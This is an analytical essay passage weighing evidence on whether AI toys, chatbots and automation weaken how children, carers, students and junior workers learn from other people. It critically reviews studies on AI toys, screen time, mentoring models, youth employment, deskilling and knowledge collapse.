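Children's play is usually unscripted, which makes it much harder for a machine. In 2026 researchers at the University of Cambridge published a study of Gabbo, Curio Interactive's soft toy with a built-in chatbot. They filmed 14 children playing with it at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk. They also surveyed early-years educators and ran discussion groups with educators and with leaders of children's charities.

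Gabbo was bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It also worked poorly with more than one person, sometimes mistaking a parent's voice for the child's. *A super-duper awesome pet* reports that this mattered because the children wanted to include other people in the game.

The toy handled feelings worse. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a three-year-old who said he was sad. The toy misheard him, told him not to worry because it was "a happy little bot", and suggested carrying on with the fun. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". The researchers worry that a child who confides in a toy instead of an adult may not get comfort from either.

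Most of the parents and educators nevertheless thought that such toys could help children learn to communicate, and some parents were keen to buy one. Educators also worried that children would love a toy that can't love them back, and that poorer families couldn't afford one. In the survey, 69 percent said that people working with young children needed more guidance on AI.

The study identifies things that can go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often they happen or how they affect children. It covered 14 children and one product, had no comparison group playing with an ordinary teddy bear, and did not follow the children afterwards. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the hugs and declarations of love may mean little, because small children are affectionate towards plenty of objects. Dezeen's headline, *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children,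 study warns*, goes well beyond what the researchers measured.

Similar problems have turned up elsewhere. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who tried AI toys at the University of Washington. They were curious at first, but, as the title suggests, frustration and antipathy followed. Brookings' *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* describes a toy with a flat battery that told a five-year-old to find a charger. The child searched the house, and the toy never suggested asking an adult.

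Manufacturers can fix many of these faults. Jenny Gibson, who co-wrote the Cambridge report, told Dezeen that the toy could answer "I love you" by saying that this was sweet, but it was a bot without feelings, and the child could give it a hug. Better speech recognition would stop the toy mistaking sadness for something else. Arguments against AI toys that depend on Gabbo's mistakes will therefore probably get weaker.

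The better an AI toy talks, the less children might have to do themselves. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", because the child should supply most of the play. A child with a silent teddy bear has to invent what the bear wants, and two children have to agree on it, which takes negotiation and probably some arguing. If the bear talks well enough to run the game, they don't get that practice. This is only an argument so far, and nobody seems to have measured the effect over years of play.

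### Screens and talk at home

A machine could reduce what children get from their parents without replacing them, by keeping the parent, the child or both occupied. *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Melhuish and Reilly, 2024) measured talk and screen time in 220 Australian families, five times between the child's first and third birthdays. Each time, the child wore a recorder for 16 hours. Software counted the words adults spoke nearby, the child's vocalisations, and the exchanges in which child and adult took turns. Researchers listened to the stretches with electronic noise to distinguish screens from other devices, such as microwaves.

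At 36 months, children averaged 172 minutes a day around screens. After adjusting for family circumstances, the researchers found that each extra minute was associated with less talk of every kind. The daily totals in the table are those per-minute differences multiplied by 172.

| Measure at 36 months | Difference per extra minute | Difference over 172 minutes | Average daily count |
|---|---|---|---|
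| Adult words | −6.6 | −1,139 | 16,303 |
| Child vocalisations | −4.9 | −843 | 3,307 |
| Exchanges | −1.1 | −194 | 734 |

The researchers calculated the totals from unrounded figures, so they report 194 exchanges rather than the 189 that 172 × 1.1 gives. The missing adult words are only about 7 percent of the average daily count, but the missing vocalisations and exchanges are about a quarter. If screens caused these differences, they mostly reduced the talk that a child takes part in, which gives the child the most practice.

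But this is an association, which doesn't show that screen time makes parents and children talk less. A parent who has to cook dinner may put on a cartoon, and would not have talked much during that half hour anyway. A child who talks little may be easier to settle with a tablet. Brushe and colleagues adjusted for the mother's education, the parent's distress and several other differences, but could not adjust for everything.

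The adjustment also changed the results a great deal. Before it, three-year-olds with more screen time vocalised more, and their number of exchanges had no clear link to screen time. The adjusted figures therefore depend heavily on the statistical model, though they could still be right. The daily totals also rest on the assumption that the hundredth minute of screen time matters as much as the first.

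The average rate of conversation also suggests that the figures are too high. An average of 734 exchanges in 16 hours is about 0.8 a minute, which is less than the estimated loss of 1.1 a minute. Children sleep for part of the recording, so the rate while they are awake must be higher, but screens would still have to stop nearly all conversation to have such a large effect, and families do talk in front of the television.

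A 2009 study that Brushe and colleagues cite gives better evidence of a causal effect. It followed 329 children and compared each child's heavy television days with that child's light ones, which rules out lasting differences between families as an explanation. Children heard 770 fewer adult words for each extra hour of audible television. Illness or rain could still have led to both more television and less talk on a given day.

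Neither study provides much evidence about AI assistants. Brushe and colleagues collected their data between 2018 and 2021, and they could detect a screen only if it made a noise. They would have missed a father silently typing questions to a chatbot while his daughter played. They also didn't record what was on the screen, and an outside expert told the Science Media Centre that good educational content might make up for some of the lost talk.

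The results somewhat weaken the argument from caregiving, because a child can spend all day with a loving parent and still get noticeably less conversation. But the average three-year-old in this study heard about 16,000 adult words a day, and ratings of kindergartners' social skills have fallen only slightly in recent years. Care seems to guarantee some practice, though not a fixed amount.

### Grandmothers

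Parents have rarely raised children alone. According to the grandmother hypothesis, which the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues developed in the 1980s and 1990s, women evolved to live long past menopause because older women who helped feed their grandchildren left more descendants. Most other female apes die around the age they stop being fertile.

The idea came from fieldwork among the Hadza, who live by hunting and gathering in northern Tanzania. Older women there spent long hours digging tubers, which young children could not dig well themselves. A young child's growth normally depended on how much food the mother gathered. When she had a new baby and gathered less, the older child's growth depended on the grandmother's work instead. The grandmother's help allowed the mother to have her next baby sooner without leaving the older child short of food.

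Later evidence broadly supports the idea that grandmothers help children survive. In 2004 Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues reported that women in historical Finnish and Canadian records had about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived beyond 50. In 2008 Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed studies of many populations and found that children with a living maternal grandmother were more likely to survive in about two-thirds of them. These findings are also associations, and may partly reflect that healthy, well-fed families tend to have both living grandmothers and living children.

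The grandmother hypothesis is mainly about food, though people sometimes cite it as proof that grandmothers evolved to teach. A grandmother who feeds a child for years will also talk, scold and show the child where to find tubers, so teaching is a likely by-product, but the Hadza evidence is about children's growth, not teaching. In a related argument, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy suggests that human babies became unusually good at reading faces and winning attention because they depended on several carers, some of whom were less committed than their mother.

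If food and childminding brought grandmothers and children together, supermarkets, pensions and nurseries began weakening that tie long before chatbots. An assistant that answers a new mother's question at 3 a.m. removes one more reason to ring her own mother. But it can't hold the baby while she sleeps, and a grandmother who comes round to do that will probably give advice too, even if the mother hasn't asked for it.

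### Caring for the old and sick

People also need care at the end of life, and demand for it is growing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of home health and personal care aides to grow by 17 percent between 2024 and 2034, far faster than employment as a whole. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 2.7 million care workers by 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. This appears to mean more work that requires patience and tact.

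Shortages on that scale are also a strong reason to use machines. Care homes have tried robots that lift people out of bed, sensors that detect falls, and robotic pets. New York State's Office for the Aging has given older people ElliQ, a tabletop device that starts conversations and reminds them to take their medicine.

The results with robots have been modest. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a furry robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did. But it was better than the same seal with its robotic features switched off only at getting people to look at it and talk to it, which suggests that much of the comfort came from having something soft to hold.

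In the late 2010s, the anthropologist James Wright watched staff try out several robots in a Japanese care home (*Robots Won't Save Japan*, 2023). The staff soon gave up on a lifting robot because it was slow to use. A humanoid robot led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and repeat its instructions. Wright concluded that the robots tended to create work instead of saving it. Today's AI systems converse far better than that humanoid did, so this evidence is a poor guide to what a machine can now say to a lonely resident, though it is a better guide to lifting and washing, where the difficulty is physical.

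If machines take over conversation before lifting, carers could be left with the physical work and less of the talking. In a care home short of staff, residents might chat to a tablet while the carers hurry from bed to bed. If the home had enough staff, it might instead use the tablet for paperwork, giving the carers more time to sit with people. Which of these happens will probably depend on budgets.

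Growing demand for carers doesn't mean that most people will practise caring. Many do now, because families provide much of the care themselves. A 2025 survey by AARP and the National Alliance for Caregiving put the number of family carers in the United States at 63 million, nearly a quarter of adults. If paid carers took over most of that work, professionals would still know how to calm a frightened person with dementia, and might well do it better than the families they replaced. But a son who visited once a month would get little practice, and would have to ask a nurse how to talk to his father.

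The argument from caregiving is therefore stronger for people who receive care than for people who give it. Everyone is cared for as a baby, but not everyone raises a child or nurses a parent, and as families get smaller, more people will reach middle age without having done either. Toddlers learn to take turns and read faces, but care at that age comes too early to teach some of the skills that critics worry about most, such as turning down an invitation kindly or ending an argument with a friend.

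## How expertise passes from experienced people to beginners

A son who has never nursed anyone could read a leaflet on dementia before visiting his father. The leaflet would say to speak slowly and not to argue, but it probably wouldn't explain how to recognize, from his father's grip on the chair, that it is time to change the subject. A good nurse can recognize this, but might struggle to explain how.

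Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Premise 4, that a lot of knowledge passes on only through contact between people, depends on such tacit knowledge.

Polanyi thought that apprentices learn such things by watching and copying. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* quotes his view that an art of this sort "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice". The apprentice even picks up rules that the master follows unknowingly. If Polanyi is right, interviewing experts before they retire will capture only part of what they know.

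People also learn by trial and error, but working near an expert does seem to help beginners. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Spain, cites research by Emanuel and colleagues on software engineers at a large American company. The researchers used the closing and reopening of offices to compare engineers who worked near experienced colleagues with engineers who didn't. Younger engineers with experienced colleagues nearby received more feedback and later wrote better code, though both groups presumably had the same manuals and internet access.

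### Why beginners pay with work

Teaching takes an expert's time, and beginners usually help with the expert's work in return. In an investment bank, a junior fills in the spreadsheets and checks the documents that a senior banker turns into advice. In the process, the junior sees which figures the senior banker distrusts. Similarly, a child who peels carrots for a cook sees how the cook decides that the sauce is ready.

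Beginners rarely pay experts in cash, Ide explains, because most have little money and a bank can't repossess know-how if they default on a loan. It is also hard to prove whether an expert has passed the know-how on. So beginners offer long hours at low pay instead. This may help explain why junior bankers accept 100-hour weeks and why the consulting firm McKinsey can reject more than 99 percent of applicants. Ide acknowledges that the appeal of a famous name on a CV is another explanation.

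A machine that does the routine work more cheaply upsets this bargain, because the beginner wants to learn as much as before but has less to offer in return. This can happen even if nobody prefers a chatbot's company to a person's, so the wish for human company does little to prevent it.

### What AI can learn from text and recordings

An AI system trained on text and recordings can pass on codified knowledge. It can also find patterns that nobody wrote down as rules, if they appear in the data. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested replies during each chat. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the software went down, agents still worked faster than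 they had before using it, so they seem to have learned something from it.

This is good evidence that some tacit knowledge can pass from experts to beginners through a machine. Ide raises the possibility that AI could spread it to far more people than a human mentor could. But customer support by text chat is an unusually favourable case, because the whole job leaves a written record. A midwife's work leaves very little written record, and so does a manager's decision to say nothing in a meeting. Cameras and sensors could record more of this kind of work, if people accepted being filmed.

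A beginner who relies on a chatbot also has to know what to ask. A colleague at the next desk may notice that the beginner is about to send the wrong file to a client and step in, but a chatbot can help only if the beginner consults it. An assistant that watched the screen all day could catch some of these mistakes, but not those made in conversations away from the computer.

### How automation could move beginners to weaker mentors

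Ide's model, in its version of June 2026, describes a way in which automation could slow the spread of expertise even if every beginner still had a job. It makes some deliberately simple assumptions:

1. People work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts.
2. A novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert he or she worked for.
3. Each project needs a fixed amount of routine work. Machines do part of it and novices do the rest, and every expert who runs a project needs more than one novice.
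4. Novices can see which experts are best and compete to work for them.
5. Wages can't fall below zero, and novices can't borrow.

Each working expert needs several novices, so there aren't enough novices for every expert. The weakest experts train no one, while the best each pass their skill to several people, which makes each generation more skilled than the one before.

If machines take over more of the routine work, each top expert needs fewer novices, and the remaining novices work under weaker experts who previously had none. Output rises immediately because the machines do the routine work better and more experts are running projects. But the novices under weaker experts learn less, so they are weaker mentors themselves one period later.

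Those novices would gladly pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no money, and they can't offer to work for less because the best experts already pay them nothing. (The zero wage stands for what in practice is very long hours on modest pay.) The expert therefore has no financial reason to prefer a novice to a machine. The expert benefits from automating now, while much of the loss falls on people the novice would have trained years later.

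Ide shows that output eventually grows each period by a factor of

(novices per expert)<sup>θ</sup>

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest. In the paper's numerical example, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth then falls from about 30 percent a period (1.7<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.30) to about 10 percent (1.2<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.10). Output jumps by 68 percent when the machines arrive, but three periods later it is slightly lower than it would have been without them. If a period lasts ten years, as the discount rate in the example suggests, the economy enjoys nearly thirty good years first. The numbers are illustrative, so this isn't a forecast.

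### An example with forty novices

Suppose, for example, that 40 experts have skills of 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 61, and 40 novices want to learn from them. If each expert who runs a project needs four novices, the top ten experts train all the novices. Those experts' skills run from 100 to 91, so the next generation has an average skill of 95.5.

If machines do half of that routine work, each expert needs only two novices. The top 20 experts, whose skills range from 100 down to 81, now train everybody, and the next generation's skill averages 90.5. Employment figures would not reveal the problem, because no novice has lost a job.

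Both averages are well above the present experts' average of 80.5. In this model, automation slows the improvement in skill from one generation to the next but doesn't reverse it. The outcome is worse if machines leave each expert needing less than one novice, because some novices then have no mentor. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model a different danger, in which people who rely on AI put less effort into learning and so add less to shared knowledge.

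Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves experts enough time, they can take on more projects and therefore more novices. In the example, an expert who needs two novices per project but runs two projects at once still trains four people, and the average returns to 95.5. If each expert ran four projects and trained eight people, the top five would train everybody, and the average would rise to 98.

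Ide expects this effect to be weak when machines are only slightly better than novices, since replacing novices with machines then saves the expert little time. It is also weak if supervising the remaining novices takes up most of the expert's day. The simple example also leaves out the possibility that an expert with eight novices may teach each of them less than an expert with two.

Some automation does not harm learning. If a junior lawyer learns nothing from numbering the pages of a contract, a machine may as well do it. Technology can also create new work for juniors. Spreadsheets ended much of the manual arithmetic in offices, but somebody then had to check the formulas.

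### How realistic the model is

The model depends only on the claim that people who start out with better mentors tend to end up better at the job. Its stronger assumption, that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly, is obviously false, and some brilliant people are terrible teachers. Ide cites some support for the weaker claim. Economists who finished their doctorates when jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Spanish workers whose first employer happened to be a large firm earned more later on, apparently in part because they learned more there. But a better first employer also offers other advantages, such as equipment and contacts.

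Some beginners can pay for their training with help from their parents. In eighteenth-century England, parents often paid a master a fee to take on their child, and parents who support a child through an unpaid internship do much the same. If machines made places with the best experts scarcer, rich families could buy a larger share of them. That would protect the passing on of expertise to some extent, but the best places would go to the richest beginners instead of the most promising.

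Nobody has shown that AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors. Ide acknowledges this, and can point only to press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. To test the idea, researchers would need to record whom each junior works with. Ordinary employment statistics count juniors but don't record this, and the counts are the subject of a long dispute.

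### Fewer jobs for young people in some occupations

The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracks employment by age.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that they dismissed more.

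*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Polanyi might have expected this pattern. If AI is the cause, employers are using it to replace what graduates learned from books, while keeping workers who learned from practice. Because those workers were once graduates themselves, this could leave fewer experienced workers in the future.

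Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs.

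Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used two public sources to check whether employment in exposed jobs had fallen further behind other jobs for young workers than for older ones. The difference was about 16 percent by the end of 2025 in state-level records of employment by industry, and about 12 percent in a national household survey running to September 2026. But when they weighted the survey data differently, the survey estimate dropped to about 2 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

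They then applied the industry measure to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when generative AI did not exist, and found relative declines of about 15 and 18 percent. So a recession can do this much damage to young people's prospects in the same industries without generative AI. In the earlier recessions, though, older workers in those industries also lost jobs, which doesn't seem to have happened this time. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to exposed jobs, but that the data aren't enough to show that AI is the cause.

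Studies comparing AI adopters with other firms have produced conflicting results on junior employment. Ide cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's finding that adopters cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. Meng and Chen cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no such decline at workplaces using AI, and work by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

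Beginners also compete with experienced workers for entry-level jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that American entry-level vacancies fell by 7.5 percent in the year to May 2026. Workers with at least ten years' experience made up 30 percent of applicants for these jobs. A firm that fills a junior post with an experienced worker gets the work done but doesn't train a beginner.

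Growth in less exposed occupations also matters for the passing on of knowledge, because a 23-year-old who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer still spends years beside an experienced person. Any loss affects particular kinds of expertise, and the employment figures are not evidence that young people in general are learning less from their elders.

### Interviews with software engineers

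Employment figures don't measure what juniors do at work or what they learn from it. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight juniors, who were students or recent graduates not yet employed. Most of the seniors said that AI let them do the simple tasks they used to give beginners, such as small bug fixes. One start-up founder had let many juniors go and noticed no effect on productivity. "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" he asked, referring to a plan that costs less than $100 a month.

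The juniors worried most about not having failed enough. One said he had taken two similar courses, doing the assignments himself in one and using ChatGPT in the other. He got the same grade in both but felt he had learned much more in the first. Another had seen only good examples and said, "I don't know what not to do." A senior engineer independently described seniority in almost the same words, as knowing how work should not be done.

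That kind of knowledge is valuable when AI writes the code, because somebody has to notice when the code is wrong. One of the seniors said that generating code now took very little effort, but checking it still took a lot. The founder who had dismissed his juniors thought that people like him could judge AI's output because they had twenty years of experience, but that the next generation would not be able to. He called this a serious, unsolved problem.

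His firm is unlikely to solve this problem alone, because a start-up that spends three years training a junior may lose that person to a competitor. Each firm therefore does better if others do the training. Larger employers may behave differently. The one senior who said that juniors' work had hardly changed worked at a large company, and Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect beginners there. This is only a reasonable guess, since it rests on a single interview.

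Yu and Moon recruited their interviewees through their own contacts. None of the juniors had started work yet, so the study has seniors' accounts of the workplace but none from beginners who might have been learning there. Some of the seniors were more hopeful. One thought that children who grow up building things with AI will reach a senior level early, by a route that today's seniors never took. He may be right, since programmers have stopped learning many skills their predecessors needed. But people who learn different skills still need a way to find out when the AI is wrong.

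### Students who ask ChatGPT instead of classmates

Students also learn from each other, and computing students were among the first who could ask AI instead. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that when they asked people for help, AI was now often involved. Some got a reply that a friend had copied from ChatGPT. One student admitted to sending such replies herself and being thanked warmly for help that wasn't her own. Others who said they were struggling were told to "just ChatGPT that instead".

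Several students said their group chats had gone quiet. Each course used to have a busy Discord channel where people asked about homework and anyone could read the answers. When students ask ChatGPT instead, classmates who never asked anything can no longer learn from the answers.

A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society noticed less contact between beginners and experienced students. That matters because older students pass on things beginners wouldn't think to ask a chatbot about, such as which professors take on research assistants. One interviewee said that conversations with people can give you knowledge you weren't looking for.

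Another student said that asking a person meant reading their tone and working out whether they were in a rush, "versus with ChatGPT, you don't have to be polite". Asking a person for help passes on knowledge and exercises social skills at the same time, so a student who avoids it loses a little of both. But she may also learn more programming with AI. Shy students often don't ask anyone, and one interviewee said that AI saved him from spending whole evenings stuck on a single problem.

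Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal and say the trends still need confirming. The interviewers asked students directly whether AI had changed their dealings with classmates, which may have encouraged the students to think of examples. In 2024, computing students probably also had more questions that ChatGPT could answer than most people did. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, few of the ordinary adult users who gave up AI mentioned turning to people for help instead. One would expect the effect to be largest in courses where everyone has the same homework.

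### Learning from an AI that gives answers

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), reports the maths experiment described earlier, which tested how well students learn with AI. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version or only their books and notes.

Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice than those without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam. A tutoring version of the chatbot raised practice scores by 127 percent without lowering exam scores.

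The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how they interacted with students. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, while the ordinary version ran on a 2023 model that often got the maths wrong. Current models make far fewer errors, which might reduce the harm or make copying even more tempting. As Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling*, the students who did worse in the exam didn't realise that the chatbot had held them back. Students who believe they are being taught well have little reason to look for a human teacher.

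In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, with adults recruited online. In three experiments, they randomly gave some people an assistant that already had the right answers, then took it away without warning. Everyone worked on the last three problems alone and could skip any of them. The table shows the average results on these problems.

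| Experiment | Solved, after using AI (%) | Solved, no AI (%) | Skipped, after using AI (%) | Skipped, no AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, second | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with an assistant could meet that requirement without knowing how to do fractions. They kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and 120 of 163 in the group without it, so the AI group contained more people who were weak at maths. In the second experiment they tested everyone before giving anyone the assistant, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

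The loss seems to depend on what people ask for. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with an assistant used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as those without AI. But people who had an assistant and ignored it solved 89 percent, well above the group that never had one. The assistant didn't teach them anything, so they must have been more able or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

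These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and nobody tested the participants again the next day. Their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. Someone annoyed at losing a helpful tool might skip a dull fraction problem they could have solved. The experiments are good evidence that people who have been given answers do slightly worse straight afterwards, but they can't show that years of this would make anyone give up easily.

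The habit of asking for answers may also be fairly easy to change. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that offered guidance first and gave the full answer only on request. Between problems, some saw messages about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of someone requesting a full answer, and people who saw them did better on a test without AI. Offering more points for working alone made no detectable difference.

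All of these experiments used school subjects, which are codified knowledge. They are relevant to premise 4 mainly because they show that easy answers can replace the practice that knowledge depends on, and that the assistant's design affects how often this happens. A good mentor also holds back answers, but can tell when a beginner has struggled long enough.

### Doctors who got used to AI

Experts can lose skill as well, and then they have less to pass on. The main evidence is the study of bowel examinations mentioned earlier, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025 in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

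In the three months after the system arrived, the doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

This was an observational study that didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients before and after were different people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises the criticisms that followed. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor would expect to find. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of their looking. And neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

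Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may have looked less carefully once they were used to a machine that drew boxes on the screen. That would still be bad for the patients, but a doctor can correct a lapse of attention much faster than a loss of skill, and can still teach a trainee what to look for.

The same paper cites research from aviation, which has used automation for longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots could still handle the controls largely as well as before, but their ability to keep track of where they were and work out what had gone wrong had declined more. Beginners most need to see experts use these last two skills, and experts who seldom use them have few chances to demonstrate them.

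A before-and-after study can't show what trainees have failed to learn if they have always worked with AI. Hospitals could find out by having trainees do some examinations with the AI switched off and an experienced doctor beside them. The trainees would also get practice, and the doctor would have to explain, or at least point to, what the AI would have highlighted.

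## Whether losses build up from one generation to the next

Premise 5 is that losses build up from one generation to the next. A trainee who never examines patients without AI will one day train others. If those new trainees learn less because their teacher knew less, and their own trainees learn less again, the loss builds up. But if the new trainees notice the gap and practise until they have filled it, the loss ends with one generation.

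Many losses correct themselves. When few people can mend old clocks, those who still can are able to charge more, which draws new people into the trade. The argument for premise 5 therefore requires a reason why this would fail, for example that nobody is left to teach the skill, or that learning it no longer seems worth the effort. Ide's model gives a reason expertise might grow more slowly, but in most versions each generation is still more skilled than the one before.

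No generation has yet grown up with AI assistants and raised children of its own, so researchers can't observe the effect directly. Instead, they have built mathematical models that show what would have to be true for losses to build up. Websites where people share what they know provide some evidence on whether the first steps of such a buildup are happening.

### Shared knowledge as a by-product

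The best-known model comes from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of a particular case. A doctor needs to know how a disease works in general and also what is wrong with this patient. The mechanism then runs as follows:

1. People make an effort to learn because they want to solve their own problem.
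2. That effort also adds a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution online, for instance.
3. Each person's contribution is tiny and mostly helps strangers, so people ignore it when they decide how hard to try.
4. AI advice solves the particular problem, so people try less hard and contribute less.
5. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and new software appear, so it shrinks unless people renew it.
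6. With less general knowledge to build on, people gain less from working on their own problems, and they try even less hard.

Step 6 makes the loss build up. Each person in the model lives for one period and inherits the general knowledge that earlier people left. Taking the advice is a sensible choice for each person because it makes them better off, but it leaves later people worse off.

In the model, knowledge of a particular case is worthless to people who have no general knowledge. This assumption seems too strong, because a driver with satellite navigation can reach the airport without knowing anything about the city. The result also depends heavily on it. If knowledge of their own case had some value by itself, people would always have some reason to work on it, and that work would keep adding a little to general knowledge.

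### The conditions for collapse

In the model, general knowledge disappears regardless of its starting level only if people's effort responds very strongly to its reward and the accuracy of AI advice exceeds a certain threshold.

The first condition is an elasticity of effort above 4, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by more than 4 percent. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third (0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66). If the elasticity is lower, there is no trap, but more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge.

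If effort responds this strongly but AI is below the accuracy threshold, whether a community keeps its general knowledge depends on how much it starts with. A community that starts below a tipping point loses its general knowledge, and that tipping point rises as AI becomes more accurate.

Nobody has measured this elasticity. That is the main point of Kallel and El Louadi's July 2026 appraisal, which they wrote partly to correct social media posts claiming that the model proves AI will destroy human knowledge. They expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because of licensing, legal liability and reputation. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, also gives mandatory training as a reason why effort might not fall.

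An elasticity above 4 would be high compared with most behaviour economists study. Studies of individual workers usually find that the elasticity of hours with respect to pay is below 1. But effort on one kind of learning could respond more than total hours do, because people can switch that effort to something else. Kallel and El Louadi suggest following teams that adopt AI at different times and counting what they add to shared repositories, while distinguishing people who contribute less from those who stop.

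### A small example

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors. A higher X means smaller errors. If people add s in each period, and the world drifts by v before the next one, then:

next X = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (X + s) + v)

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that v is 0.05 and X starts at 4.

| Added each period (s) | Where X ends up | Typical error (1 ÷ √X) |
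|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays at 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | Settles near 1.9 | 0.73 |
| 0 | Falls towards zero | Grows without limit |

In the first row, 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 5 + 0.05) = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so people contribute just enough to offset the drift. In the second row, they contribute 80 percent less, but the typical error grows by less than 50 percent. If they stop contributing, X takes five periods to halve and another ten to halve again.

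The example keeps s fixed, but in the full model people contribute less as X falls, which is where the figure of 4 comes from. When knowledge is scarce, the contributions needed to maintain it are roughly proportional to X squared, so a community with a quarter as much knowledge needs only a sixteenth of the contributions. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so it falls by half. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth (0.5<sup>4</sup>), which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. If effort responds more strongly, contributions are too low and knowledge declines towards zero.

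In the equation, knowledge goes out of date, but each new generation automatically inherits the whole stock. That is reasonable for codified knowledge in a library, but it poorly describes tacit knowledge, such as how the onions in a grandmother's stew should smell, which disappears when the last person who has it dies, even if it is still correct. The model therefore leaves out the kind of loss that premise 4 is mostly about. It may also exaggerate how quickly knowledge about people goes out of date, since how to comfort a baby changes much less from decade to decade than software does.

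### Making AI less accurate on purpose

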